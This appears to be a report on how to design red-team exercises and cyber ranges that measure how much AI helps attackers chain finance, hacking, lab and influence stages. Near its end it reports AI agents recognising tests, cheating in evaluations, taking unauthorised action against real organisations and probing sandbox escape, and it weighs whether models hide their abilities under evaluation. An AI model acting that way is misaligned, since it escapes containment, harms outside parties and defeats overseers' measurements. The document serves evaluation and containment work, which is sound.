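Only the red team's coordinator sees the whole chain, and the specialists never meet. The coordinator may use AI after one specialist delivers a result and until the next accepts it. This is the reverse of the confined arm described earlier, which allowed AI within stages but not between them. The specialists work without AI in every arm, so any difference between arms comes from the handoffs.

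Suppose the network specialist delivers the stolen folder. The control cell passes it to the coordinator unedited. With or without AI, the coordinator has to find the booking schedule, notice its date and write a brief for the laboratory specialist. That specialist can accept the brief, refuse it or ask a written question. In replying, the specialist may say what is missing ("this timetable is for the wrong month") but not where to find it ("look in the maintenance emails"). Every exchange takes time from the deadline, so the coordinator cannot keep sending rough drafts until one works.

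An observer reads all the messages and marks any advice outside the specialist's own stage. Graders then treat the run as rescued from that point. The observer will sometimes find this hard to judge, because a competent laboratory specialist knows a little about booking systems, so organisers should agree on examples before the first run.

Because team composition has a large effect, organisers can use the same pool of specialists for every arm. Each specialist would work equally often with coordinators who have AI and with those who don't, on a different invented company each time, without being told which coordinators have AI. An unusually good network specialist would then help both arms. Switching arms is harder for coordinators, because they may learn from AI how to write a good brief. Organisers should therefore recruit more coordinators and randomly assign each to one arm.

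These rules test whether AI helps carry out an existing plan. To test whether it helps find one, organisers could give the coordinator only the goal and a list of ten available specialists, including several who aren't needed for the four-stage plan. If the list had only the four needed specialists, the coordinator could guess the stages from it.

### Do the experts supply the links themselves?

Four specialists working together will explain their work to one another with or without AI, which makes it hard to isolate the AI's contribution to integrating their knowledge. The RAND study had this problem on a smaller scale. Cells in every arm could include a strategist and a biologist, so people could connect the biology to the operation themselves. The lack of a clear difference between arms might mean that the models were poor at integration, or that the cells did not need help with it.

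Keeping the specialists apart solves part of the problem, and adding an arm in which they talk freely shows how much difference their conversation makes. Organisers can do this for one handoff without repeating the whole attack. Suppose they give the same kind of stolen folder to fresh teams, 24 in each arm, with these invented results:

| Who connects the network and laboratory stages | Usable timetables |
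|---|---|
| Coordinator without AI | 6 of 24 |
| Coordinator with AI | 14 of 24 |
| AI alone, with a person who only passes on its messages | 11 of 24 |
| Specialists talking freely, without AI | 18 of 24 |

AI raises the coordinator's success rate from 25% to 58%, a gain of 33 percentage points with an approximate 95% interval of 7 to 60. Letting the specialists talk freely raises it by 50 points, so AI helps about two-thirds as much. If the organisers had tested AI only with specialists who could talk freely, the starting rate would have been 75% and AI could have added at most 25 points.

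A good counterargument is that AI may look valuable only because the rules forbid the specialists from meeting, which real conspirators could do. Whether this is a problem depends on the attacker. For a close-knit group that already includes all four specialists, free conversation without AI is the right baseline, and a small uplift would be the correct result. A lone attacker who hires strangers online may be unable to let them meet, because they might recognise the plan and report it, so the separated arms are more realistic in that case. Exercise organisers should publish both comparisons and say which attacker each one represents.

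Separated team members can still pass expertise to one another through their replies. When the laboratory specialist refuses a timetable and asks for the right month, the coordinator learns something that a less careful specialist might not have mentioned. All the separated arms get this help, so the comparison between them remains fair, but their success rates may overstate how often a real group with weaker members would succeed.

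Organisers could give every team the same prewritten list of requirements instead of a specialist's replies. This would make the help easier to control, but organisers could not adapt the list to an unexpected solution. A sensible compromise is to use live specialists for complete runs and the list for repeated tests of a single handoff. If AI helps much more with live specialists than with the list, the experts' questions may be supplying the missing links.

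## Whether experts can stand in for attackers without their skills

A combined red team has a specialist for every stage, but a real group may be skilled in only one domain. A red team with a biologist would be a poor model of fraudsters who attempted the four-stage plan with no laboratory experience. Organisers could ask the biologist to act like a beginner, but psychologists have found that people are bad at setting aside what they know.

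### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' earnings from financial reports. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and were paid for guessing the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned towards the real earnings, which the first group could not have known. The researchers described this "curse of knowledge" with a simple formula:

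guess about others = *w* × what you know + (1 − *w*) × what they would think

A *w* of 0 means no bias, and a *w* of 1 means you assume that everyone knows what you know. As a loose illustration, suppose a laboratory specialist could choose the right machines from the stolen folder in one hour and a fraudster would need nine. With *w* at 0.5, the specialist would predict that the fraudster would need five hours.

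Telling people the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias, but letting them trade an asset whose value depended on the first group's predictions cut it by about half. Exercise staff could similarly bet on how beginners will do, though some of the bias would probably remain.

In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) studied how well people predict the time novices need to complete a complex task. People with more expertise made worse predictions, and techniques meant to correct their underestimates did not help much. People with intermediate expertise may predict better, so organisers could ask a second-year biology student to estimate how long the laboratory stage would take a beginner.

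Experts may also misjudge which steps beginners will find hard. In Tullis and Feder's *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions three times, learning the answers as they went. Each time, they estimated how many other students would know each answer without studying it. As they learned, their estimates became less accurate overall, and they got worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that learners lose the clues that showed them what was difficult. If so, a biologist told to think like a beginner will still lack those clues.

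*The Curse of Expertise* (2016), a different study from Hinds's, found that people overestimate how well they can explain topics, and that even highly educated people do so in their own field. A network specialist handing work to the laboratory may therefore think the brief is complete when it isn't.

### Earlier tests without the usual experts

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California tested whether a small nation could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory's *Briefing on the Nth Country Experiment* describes the imagined attacker as a nation that wanted ten to twenty weapons. The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The three participants had recent doctorates in physics but little or no experience of nuclear physics. They used public information, and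 laboratory staff did computations and experiments for them.

The participants produced a design the laboratory considered "credible" after three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003). The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that the study's conclusion was, in effect, that weapon design had no secrets left.

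The public evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. The Energy Department partly declassified Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) in 1995, but withheld the list of publications the physicists had read and the conclusions about whether the design was practical. The claim that the device would have worked comes from later interviews with the participants. A country with a design would also still need nuclear material, and the National Security Archive treats obtaining it as a major obstacle.

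The experiment is a useful precedent for choosing people who lack specific knowledge, but its participants were trained physicists. The laboratory's support may also have helped them more than a real attacker's staff could. In an AI assessment, a technician who runs calculations for the red team should not correct a badly chosen calculation, because the result would then partly reflect the technician's expertise.

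In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon project that the New York Times disclosed in September 2001, a small team used commercially available equipment to set up a production plant in Nevada and make a harmless substitute for a biological weapon. The work took place around 1999 and 2000. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency wanted to know whether terrorists or a hostile state could do this, and whether anyone would notice. Much of the public dispute was about whether such secret projects complied with the treaty banning biological weapons. How much the result shows about attackers depends on how closely the team's training matched theirs. The team also worked for the government, so it didn't have to fear arrest.

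### Beginners in a laboratory

Neither government project had a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory methods. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, with up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

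One group used the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
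| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no clear difference to whether people completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The cell culture result was close to statistical significance, and people with AI finished that task about six days sooner. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect or may make success less likely.

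So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. More detailed records suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The forecasts for this trial fit the psychological research. Biology experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, and the one for the AI group was five times the actual result. Cell culture, however, was easier than the researchers had expected. They had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of the forecasters weren't biologists, so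 the curse of knowledge can't explain the whole error, but the results are a good reason to pilot a stage with real beginners before setting its difficulty.

The trial also shows why quick answers may not help at a handoff. When participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but got them right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

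The participants did not have to combine the tasks into one end-to-end process, so the trial provides little evidence on whether beginners can use their own earlier results in later tasks. The trial also excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, for which a group would need skills from other domains.

### Beginners at a computer

A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. James Zhang, who wrote the threat-actor taxonomy and was not one of the trial's researchers, cites it for a fourfold gain in accuracy.

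The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Beginners with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so older models in the laboratory trial do not explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because an increase of three and a half times lies above the interval for a typical laboratory task. The kind of work probably matters more. At a computer, a participant can copy a model's answer into the answer box, while in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than beginners using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the beginners with AI scored 25%.

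The main outcomes also differ. The laboratory trial required success in three difficult tasks, so someone who improved at two but failed the third counted as a failure. In the computer trial, every additional correct answer counted toward the result.

AI did not help beginners on one long virology task. Those with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. The organisers had given them the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. This suggests that a test with prepared inputs can hide the help AI gives in finding or preparing them. The evidence is weak, however, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

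Beginners were overconfident both with and without AI. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI scored only about 45% on average, and those without it about 35%. In a multi-domain plan, a confident beginner could pass on a wrong answer that the next person has no way to check. Before each handoff, organisers should therefore ask participants how certain they are, then compare that certainty with the graders' marks.

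Neither trial measures what beginners can do with current models, which are considerably more capable than the ones tested. Anthropic's 2026 trials used a newer model, but their participants had doctorates in biology.

### Choosing the missing skills

Developers' policies define a novice differently. According to James Zhang's survey, OpenAI defines one as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Many participants in the laboratory trial fit this definition, because half came from biological fields. The ten people who answered most of the written questions in the computer trial probably did not fit it, because they had backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science.

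Amazon's policy describes a biological attacker who is not an expert in the subject and a cyber attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. If one group carried out both attacks, it would have moderate skill in one domain and little in the other. The policy describes the two attackers separately, so it does not cover how such a group would connect the attacks.

When organisers use James Zhang's taxonomy for a multi-domain plan, they should record prior knowledge separately for every domain. Three invented groups could attempt the four-stage plan:

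| Group | Finance | Cyber | Biology (stand-in) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud ring | Expert | Some training | None | Some training |
| Hackers | Some training | Expert | None | None |
| Laboratory workers | None | None | Expert | None |

Organisers then have to set the other attributes, such as money and time. A RAND scheme summarised by James Zhang includes a lone attacker who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. Those limits are specific enough to build an exercise around. Organisers could give all three groups the same limits to show how much their different skills matter, or give each group realistic limits to better represent the actual threat.

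Organisers should recruit people who fit the profile and check their knowledge with a short test beforehand, because a job title does not show everything a person knows. A fraud investigator, for example, may have studied biology. The test should cover general knowledge of the field and leave out the exercise's own tasks, so that participants do not learn what to expect.

### The crossover design

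In a crossover study, each person attempts similar tasks with and without AI, and so serves as their own control. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten participants, who alternated between the two conditions. In a multi-domain version, each specialist would attempt the stages outside their own field.

Suppose 24 specialists in finance, networks and influence attempt the laboratory stage twice, for two different invented companies. Half use AI the first time and half use it the second time, and organisers also vary which company comes first. The results below are invented:

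| Order | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| With AI, then without AI | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

With AI, 15 of the 24 attempts succeed (63%), compared with 7 of 24 without it (29%), a difference of 33 percentage points. If ten people succeeded only with AI and two only without it, the approximate 95% interval for the difference would be 8 to 58 points. If each person made only one attempt, organisers would need about 48 people for similar precision.

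The drawback is that people remember what they learned from AI. Unaided specialists succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts if they had already used AI, and in 2 of 12 if they hadn't. General practice seems unlikely to explain much of this difference, because specialists using AI did only slightly better on second attempts (8 of 12) than on first attempts (7 of 12). Using only first attempts would avoid the problem and give a larger uplift of 42 percentage points, but with a much wider interval of 7 to 77. A long break between attempts does not solve the problem, because participants may not forget a useful method.

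Organisers can also measure how far AI closes the skill gap:

share of gap closed = (outsiders with AI − outsiders without AI) ÷ (specialists without AI − outsiders without AI)

If laboratory specialists working without AI succeed 75% of the time, the gap between them and the outsiders is 46 percentage points. AI closes 33 of those points, or about 73% of the gap. This percentage is unreliable when the two groups perform almost equally well without AI, because a small error in either group's success rate changes it a lot.

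The crossover tests individual stages. To include a handoff, organisers could have network specialists turn the stolen folder into a timetable themselves and then plan the laboratory task from it. A beginner who misread the folder would then be planning from a faulty timetable.

### Teams with one specialist missing

A second design keeps the whole plan but removes one specialist from each team. Someone from one of the other three fields takes the empty place, because a smaller team would also have fewer hands. Suppose each type of team makes 40 end-to-end runs with AI and 40 without it, with these invented results:

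| Missing specialist | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Finance | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Networks | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| Laboratory | 7.5% | 30% | 22.5 points |
| Influence | 22.5% | 35% | 12.5 points |

A team with AI but no laboratory specialist succeeds as often as a full team without AI. Teams that lack a network specialist still perform poorly with AI. An exercise that used only full teams would have shown a modest uplift of 10 points and missed both results.

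The design needs many complete runs. Even with the 400 used for these figures, the estimate that AI uplift is 12.5 points larger for teams without a laboratory specialist than for full teams has an approximate 95% interval of −14 to 39. Organisers could reduce the number of runs by using a crossover to find the stage where AI helps outsiders most, then doing complete runs only with full teams and teams that lack the specialist for that stage.

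Organisers should match the teams on general ability and experience with AI. In RAND's 2023 exercise, who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had access to a model. Organisers should also give every team basic training in using AI before assigning the arms, as in the laboratory trial. Otherwise a difference in prompting skill might look like a difference between domains.

### When to use experts

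Experts are the right stand-ins for some attackers. James Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme can employ biologists, so a trial with philosophy students would provide little evidence of how much the model could help one.

Experts can also show how much a model can contribute when its user asks good questions and recognises mistakes. Beginners may fail because they don't know what to ask, which better software or more practice could fix. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Before releasing a model, developers need to know what a skilled user could do with it, because they may be unable to withdraw it later.

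However, expert results are not always an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners tended to do better when they deferred more to the models. An expert who trusts their own judgement might reject a correct answer that a beginner would accept. Experts may also show little uplift because they succeed so often without AI.

Groups without an expert may be able to recruit one, so organisers could let teams hire a specialist from the control cell's list. Suppose the fraud ring has $50,000 and 12 weeks, and hiring a laboratory specialist costs $20,000 and takes three weeks. Teams with AI may save the money and do the work themselves, while those without it hire someone. Comparing only their success rates would then miss part of what AI contributed, so organisers should also record how much money and time each team had left.

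Organisers can sensibly start with experts using AI, who can quickly show which stages and handoffs are possible. They can then give those stages to people who lack the relevant skills. They should also give beginners a few stages the experts failed, in case the experts' own habits caused the failure.

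## End-to-end runs in cyber ranges and simulated environments

Evaluators can let an AI agent attempt a whole attack without human help if they have a safe place to run it. Cyber specialists use cyber ranges for this, and the best agents now complete simulated attacks with dozens of steps. These attacks take place entirely within a computer network, so testing the four-stage plan in the same way would require a range that also simulates a bank, a laboratory and the public.

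### How a range for AI agents works

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its ranges from simulated hosts (individual computers), services and vulnerabilities, which its experts arrange into an attack chain. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test its ability to break in.

Evaluators give the agent a goal, such as copying a protected file, and a computer with standard security-testing tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next one. This continues until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which AISI counts in tokens. The designers group the steps into milestones so that graders can see how far each run got. Evaluators then read the log of commands and results to find out where a run went wrong.

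Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators handle this with context compaction, which typically replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The summary can omit a detail that matters later, such as the date on a file, so an agent can lose information even when it doesn't hand work to another agent.

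AISI's earlier cyber tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent exploits a weakness to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

Most ranges contain weaknesses that the designers planted to guarantee a route to the goal, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, though one genuine flaw is a small sample. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model succeeded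 on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the most difficult group.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-documented range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 hosts. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends when the agent copies sensitive data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

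These are the main results for runs of up to 100 million tokens:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. AISI assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that by the time of that assessment, four closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and that the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 did much worse, but its developer planned to release it for anyone to download, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting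 the attack.

Ten runs per model are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

The average number of steps is hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. An attacker who needed the database would have gained little from those seven runs.

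Organisers learn more about reliability from complete attacks. If a failed step ended the run, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish a 32-step chain in 30% of its attempts, and about 98% of the time to finish it in 60%. Agents in a range can retry, so these figures are success rates for each step after all retries. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of complete attacks.

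Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger allowance would have taken it further.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026, AISI had a harder test than "The Last Ones". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

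GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168.

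The agents received only the goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is relevant to integration because the agents had to work out for themselves which findings belonged together.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration error made AISI's test easier than planned by giving the agents extra access to internal systems, though no login details. The runs therefore show what the models could do from inside the network but give little evidence of whether they could have broken in. AISI will test both starting positions in the next version.

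Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security team, real users or cloud services. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

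### From long attacks to attacks across domains

An agent that completes a 32-step attack has kept track of its goal, remembered what it found and recovered from mistakes. A four-stage plan requires these abilities too. So if a current agent failed at the laboratory handoff, the plan's length alone would be a less convincing explanation than it was a year earlier.

Models used to struggle with long sequences of tasks, even within the cyber domain. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that wrote code or analysed networks well but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but when models fail in these ways, such tests overstate it.

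The gap between single tasks and complete scenarios may be closing. Average success on Irregular's complete scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved 20 of 22 separate tasks, but that result cannot be directly compared with its scenario average, because the tasks were different and each counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

Success inside a network still does not show that an agent can carry work into another domain, because cyber ranges give agents a lot of quick, reliable feedback that the four-stage plan would not. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out almost immediately whether it works. A timetable for the wrong month looks much like a correct one, so the agent may not discover the mistake until the laboratory turns it away.

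Organisers could measure how much this feedback matters by building two versions of the laboratory's booking system. One rejects an outdated timetable immediately. The other accepts it, but the booking fails a week later in simulated time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs with the first version and 7 of 20 with the second. The difference is 45 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 18 to 72. More than half of the agent's successes at this handoff with the first version would then depend on an error message that a real attacker might not receive.

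"Cooling Tower" comes a little closer to a second domain because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on this range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the equipment. The newer version got through both parts in three runs. This is some evidence of transfer between specialisms, but both parts still consist of computers that respond to commands, and neither requires the agent to deceive a bank's fraud department or plan a laboratory task.

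### Adding a bank, a laboratory and a public

A wider range for the four-stage example could have these parts:

| Stage | Simulated environment | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money | A mock bank with invented customers, an invented currency and fraud checks | Money the agent can spend |
| Enter the network | A cyber range for the invented company | A copy of the laboratory files |
| Plan the laboratory task | A supplier, a booking system and a simulated machine that mixes food dyes | The right colour, mixed by the deadline |
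| Spread the rumour | A closed social network of simulated users | A fall in confidence in the company |

Mixing dyes to match a colour is harmless, and software can check the result. The agent still has to order the right supplies, reserve a suitable machine and write instructions it can follow. The task is therefore a reasonable test of planning and integration, but it provides no evidence about whether the agent could do dangerous biology. Organisers would have to assess that separately and should not combine the two results into one claim.

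The four environments need a common clock and a common budget; otherwise they are separate tests running on one computer. Suppose the agent gets its money past the bank's checks on day 6 and orders the dyes. The supplier delivers them five days later, on day 11, but the agent has booked the machine for day 10. The plan fails, even though separate tests would have passed the payment, the order and the booking.

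The supplier should sometimes run out of stock or ask who the customer is. The company's files should include old schedules and irrelevant documents. Organisers should give the agent only the final goal and include services it does not need.

A large advantage of simulated environments over exercises with people is that organisers can save the complete state at the end of a stage and start many copies from that point. They can compare these with copies in which an expert has replaced one item, such as a stolen folder, with a reference input. Every copy keeps the effects of earlier stages, such as a small remaining budget, a missed deadline or a suspicious bank, which a new team given only the saved folder would not inherit. Organisers should also save the agent's notes and working memory, because without them the agent can't draw on what it learned in earlier stages.

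Developers and evaluators already have some methods that could help organisers design the mock bank. AISI has developed a method for measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. In July 2025, AISI also reported on an international exercise that tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, although testing several domains in one exercise does not by itself test the links between them.

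Ho's student project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, tested four models on a web application and a simulated water-treatment plant. It scored the agents on the security problems they found and, to measure unwanted side effects, on whether they kept the systems available.

The most relevant earlier result for the laboratory stage is from Lee and colleagues, who found that agents can take the first steps with specialised biological software. In October 2026, AISI reported tests of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Turning a scientific paper into working software is close to an integration step because it requires both biology and programming. A harmless version could have the agent turn a paper about food dyes into instructions for the mixing machine.

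For the rumour, organisers could start with results from real people. AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people could help organisers check whether simulated users are too easy or too hard to convince. They would need other evidence on how a rumour spreads between users, because a study of one-to-one conversations would not show this.

### Missing defenders and simplified people

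"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose an agent completes the range 60% of the time without defenders, 15 of its steps could trigger an alert, and a security team would have a 10% chance of stopping the attack after each one. The agent would get past all 15 with a probability of 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, and its completion rate would fall to about 12%.

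This estimate could be too pessimistic about the agent, which had no reason to avoid detection in a range without defenders. Organisers can first record the alerts that a security team would have seen. They can then repeat the runs after telling the agent that the attack will end if it triggers a certain number of alerts. Human defenders like those in Locked Shields would be a harder test, but they would need to work in shifts, since the median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours.

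People are harder to simulate than alarms. A mock bank clerk who approves every request makes fraud too easy, while one who refuses every unusual request makes it impossible. Where they can, organisers should base these characters' behaviour on real records, such as the share of suspicious payments that a bank actually stops. Otherwise, they should run the scenario with trusting characters and again with suspicious ones, and report both results.

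Even a careful simulation leaves things out. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the UK's science department and the NCSC acknowledge that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how these systems perform in practice. Organisers can reduce this problem by checking individual parts of the simulation against reality. For example, bank staff could try to process the agent's fictional paperwork without knowing whether a person or a model had prepared it.

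### Agents that recognise a test or cheat

An agent may work out that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely). The agent also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had already taken countermeasures.

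This experiment measured what an agent could learn and did not show that the knowledge changed how it behaved. That knowledge could affect a capability assessment in either direction. A model might hide its abilities because it expects evaluators to restrict it, or attack more freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. Four connected environments also contain many more clues that they are simulated than one does, such as customers who all have the same writing style or a social network that is only a week old.

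Organisers could run the same scenario in two versions, one as realistic as possible and one openly labelled as a simulation. If success rates differ, they should report both and investigate why. Similar rates would be reassuring only if the agent believed the realistic version, so organisers should check the logs for comments about whether the company or bank is real.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a range that covers several domains, graders may struggle to tell cheating from a discovery. Suppose an agent breaks into a mock bank's computers and gives itself money instead of defrauding a customer. The exercise should count this as a new link between cyber and finance if the agent used a weakness in the fictional bank, but if it altered the software that runs the simulation, it has found a fault in the test. Organisers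 should mark the boundary between the fictional systems and the simulation software before the first run, and keep the scoring software on separate machines.

### Containing the agent

In 2026, several AI developers and evaluators reported that agents in cyber tests had reached real organisations. Senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Meta described such incidents at the company and its competitors. In AISI's own incident, agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI discovered it in an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs.

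AISI described the exercise as routine, so organisers cannot reserve strict containment for tests they expect to be dangerous. They also cannot rely on instructions to stay within the range, because an agent might ignore them or mistake a real company for a simulated one, which becomes easier as the range becomes more realistic.

Organisers of a multi-domain range also have more reasons to connect it to the outside world, because a real search engine, e-mail service or supplier's website would make the scenario more convincing with little effort. They should use saved copies and invented services instead, and make sure that no account in the range can move real money, contact a real person or place a real order.

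Evaluators also have to verify that the range is isolated. The configuration error in Zero Energy gave the agents extra access inside the range and didn't expose anyone outside it, but it shows that even experienced designers can build a network that differs from their plans. Before each series of runs, someone who did not build the range should try to reach the outside from every part of it, and repeat the check after any change. AI can help with these checks, and AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. It has also built a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

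Organisers can study unauthorised behaviour without putting anyone at risk by adding fictional organisations and declaring them off limits in the instructions. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A wider cyber range could include an off-limits bank and laboratory, and graders could record whether the agent attacked either one, even if it reached its assigned goal.

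Someone has to watch the runs as they happen. AISI ran Zero Energy offline but still monitored the agents' actions separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each add up to about 180 hours, so monitors will need software that alerts them to important events. The software should report failed attempts to leave the range as well as successful ones, because a failed attempt gives organisers time to act.

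The person on duty needs the authority to stop any run immediately, without asking a manager or the developer. The stop control must be on a system that the agent cannot reach, and using it should preserve the logs. Organisers should decide in advance which events require a stop, such as any connection to an address outside the range, because staff who decide on the day may be tempted to let an expensive run continue.

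If an agent reaches a real organisation, the organisers have to tell that organisation quickly, even before they know exactly what happened, because its staff may be treating the activity as a criminal attack and shutting down services. The notice should give the time of the activity, the systems it may have affected and a contact to call, and it should come from a named person who has the run's logs. For a multi-domain exercise, organisers should prepare contacts at banks, laboratory suppliers and social media companies as well as the usual cyber authorities, because a security team may not know whom to warn about a false payment or an order for laboratory supplies.

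## Language models as simulated adversaries and response cells

Software can simulate a company's computers, but the four-stage example also needs people, such as a bank clerk to deceive and a supplier to take orders. Exercises for human teams also need an opponent. Language models can now play these roles and act as umpires.

Organisers often use a language model because they lack the right specialist. Few people can play a foreign government convincingly, and those who can have their own biases, as Wolfe notes in *Playing the Adversary* (2026). Models can also play hundreds of games in hours, according to an article in War on the Rocks, while human players would need months to play dozens. A model umpire can rule quickly enough to keep play moving.

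### How a simulated player works

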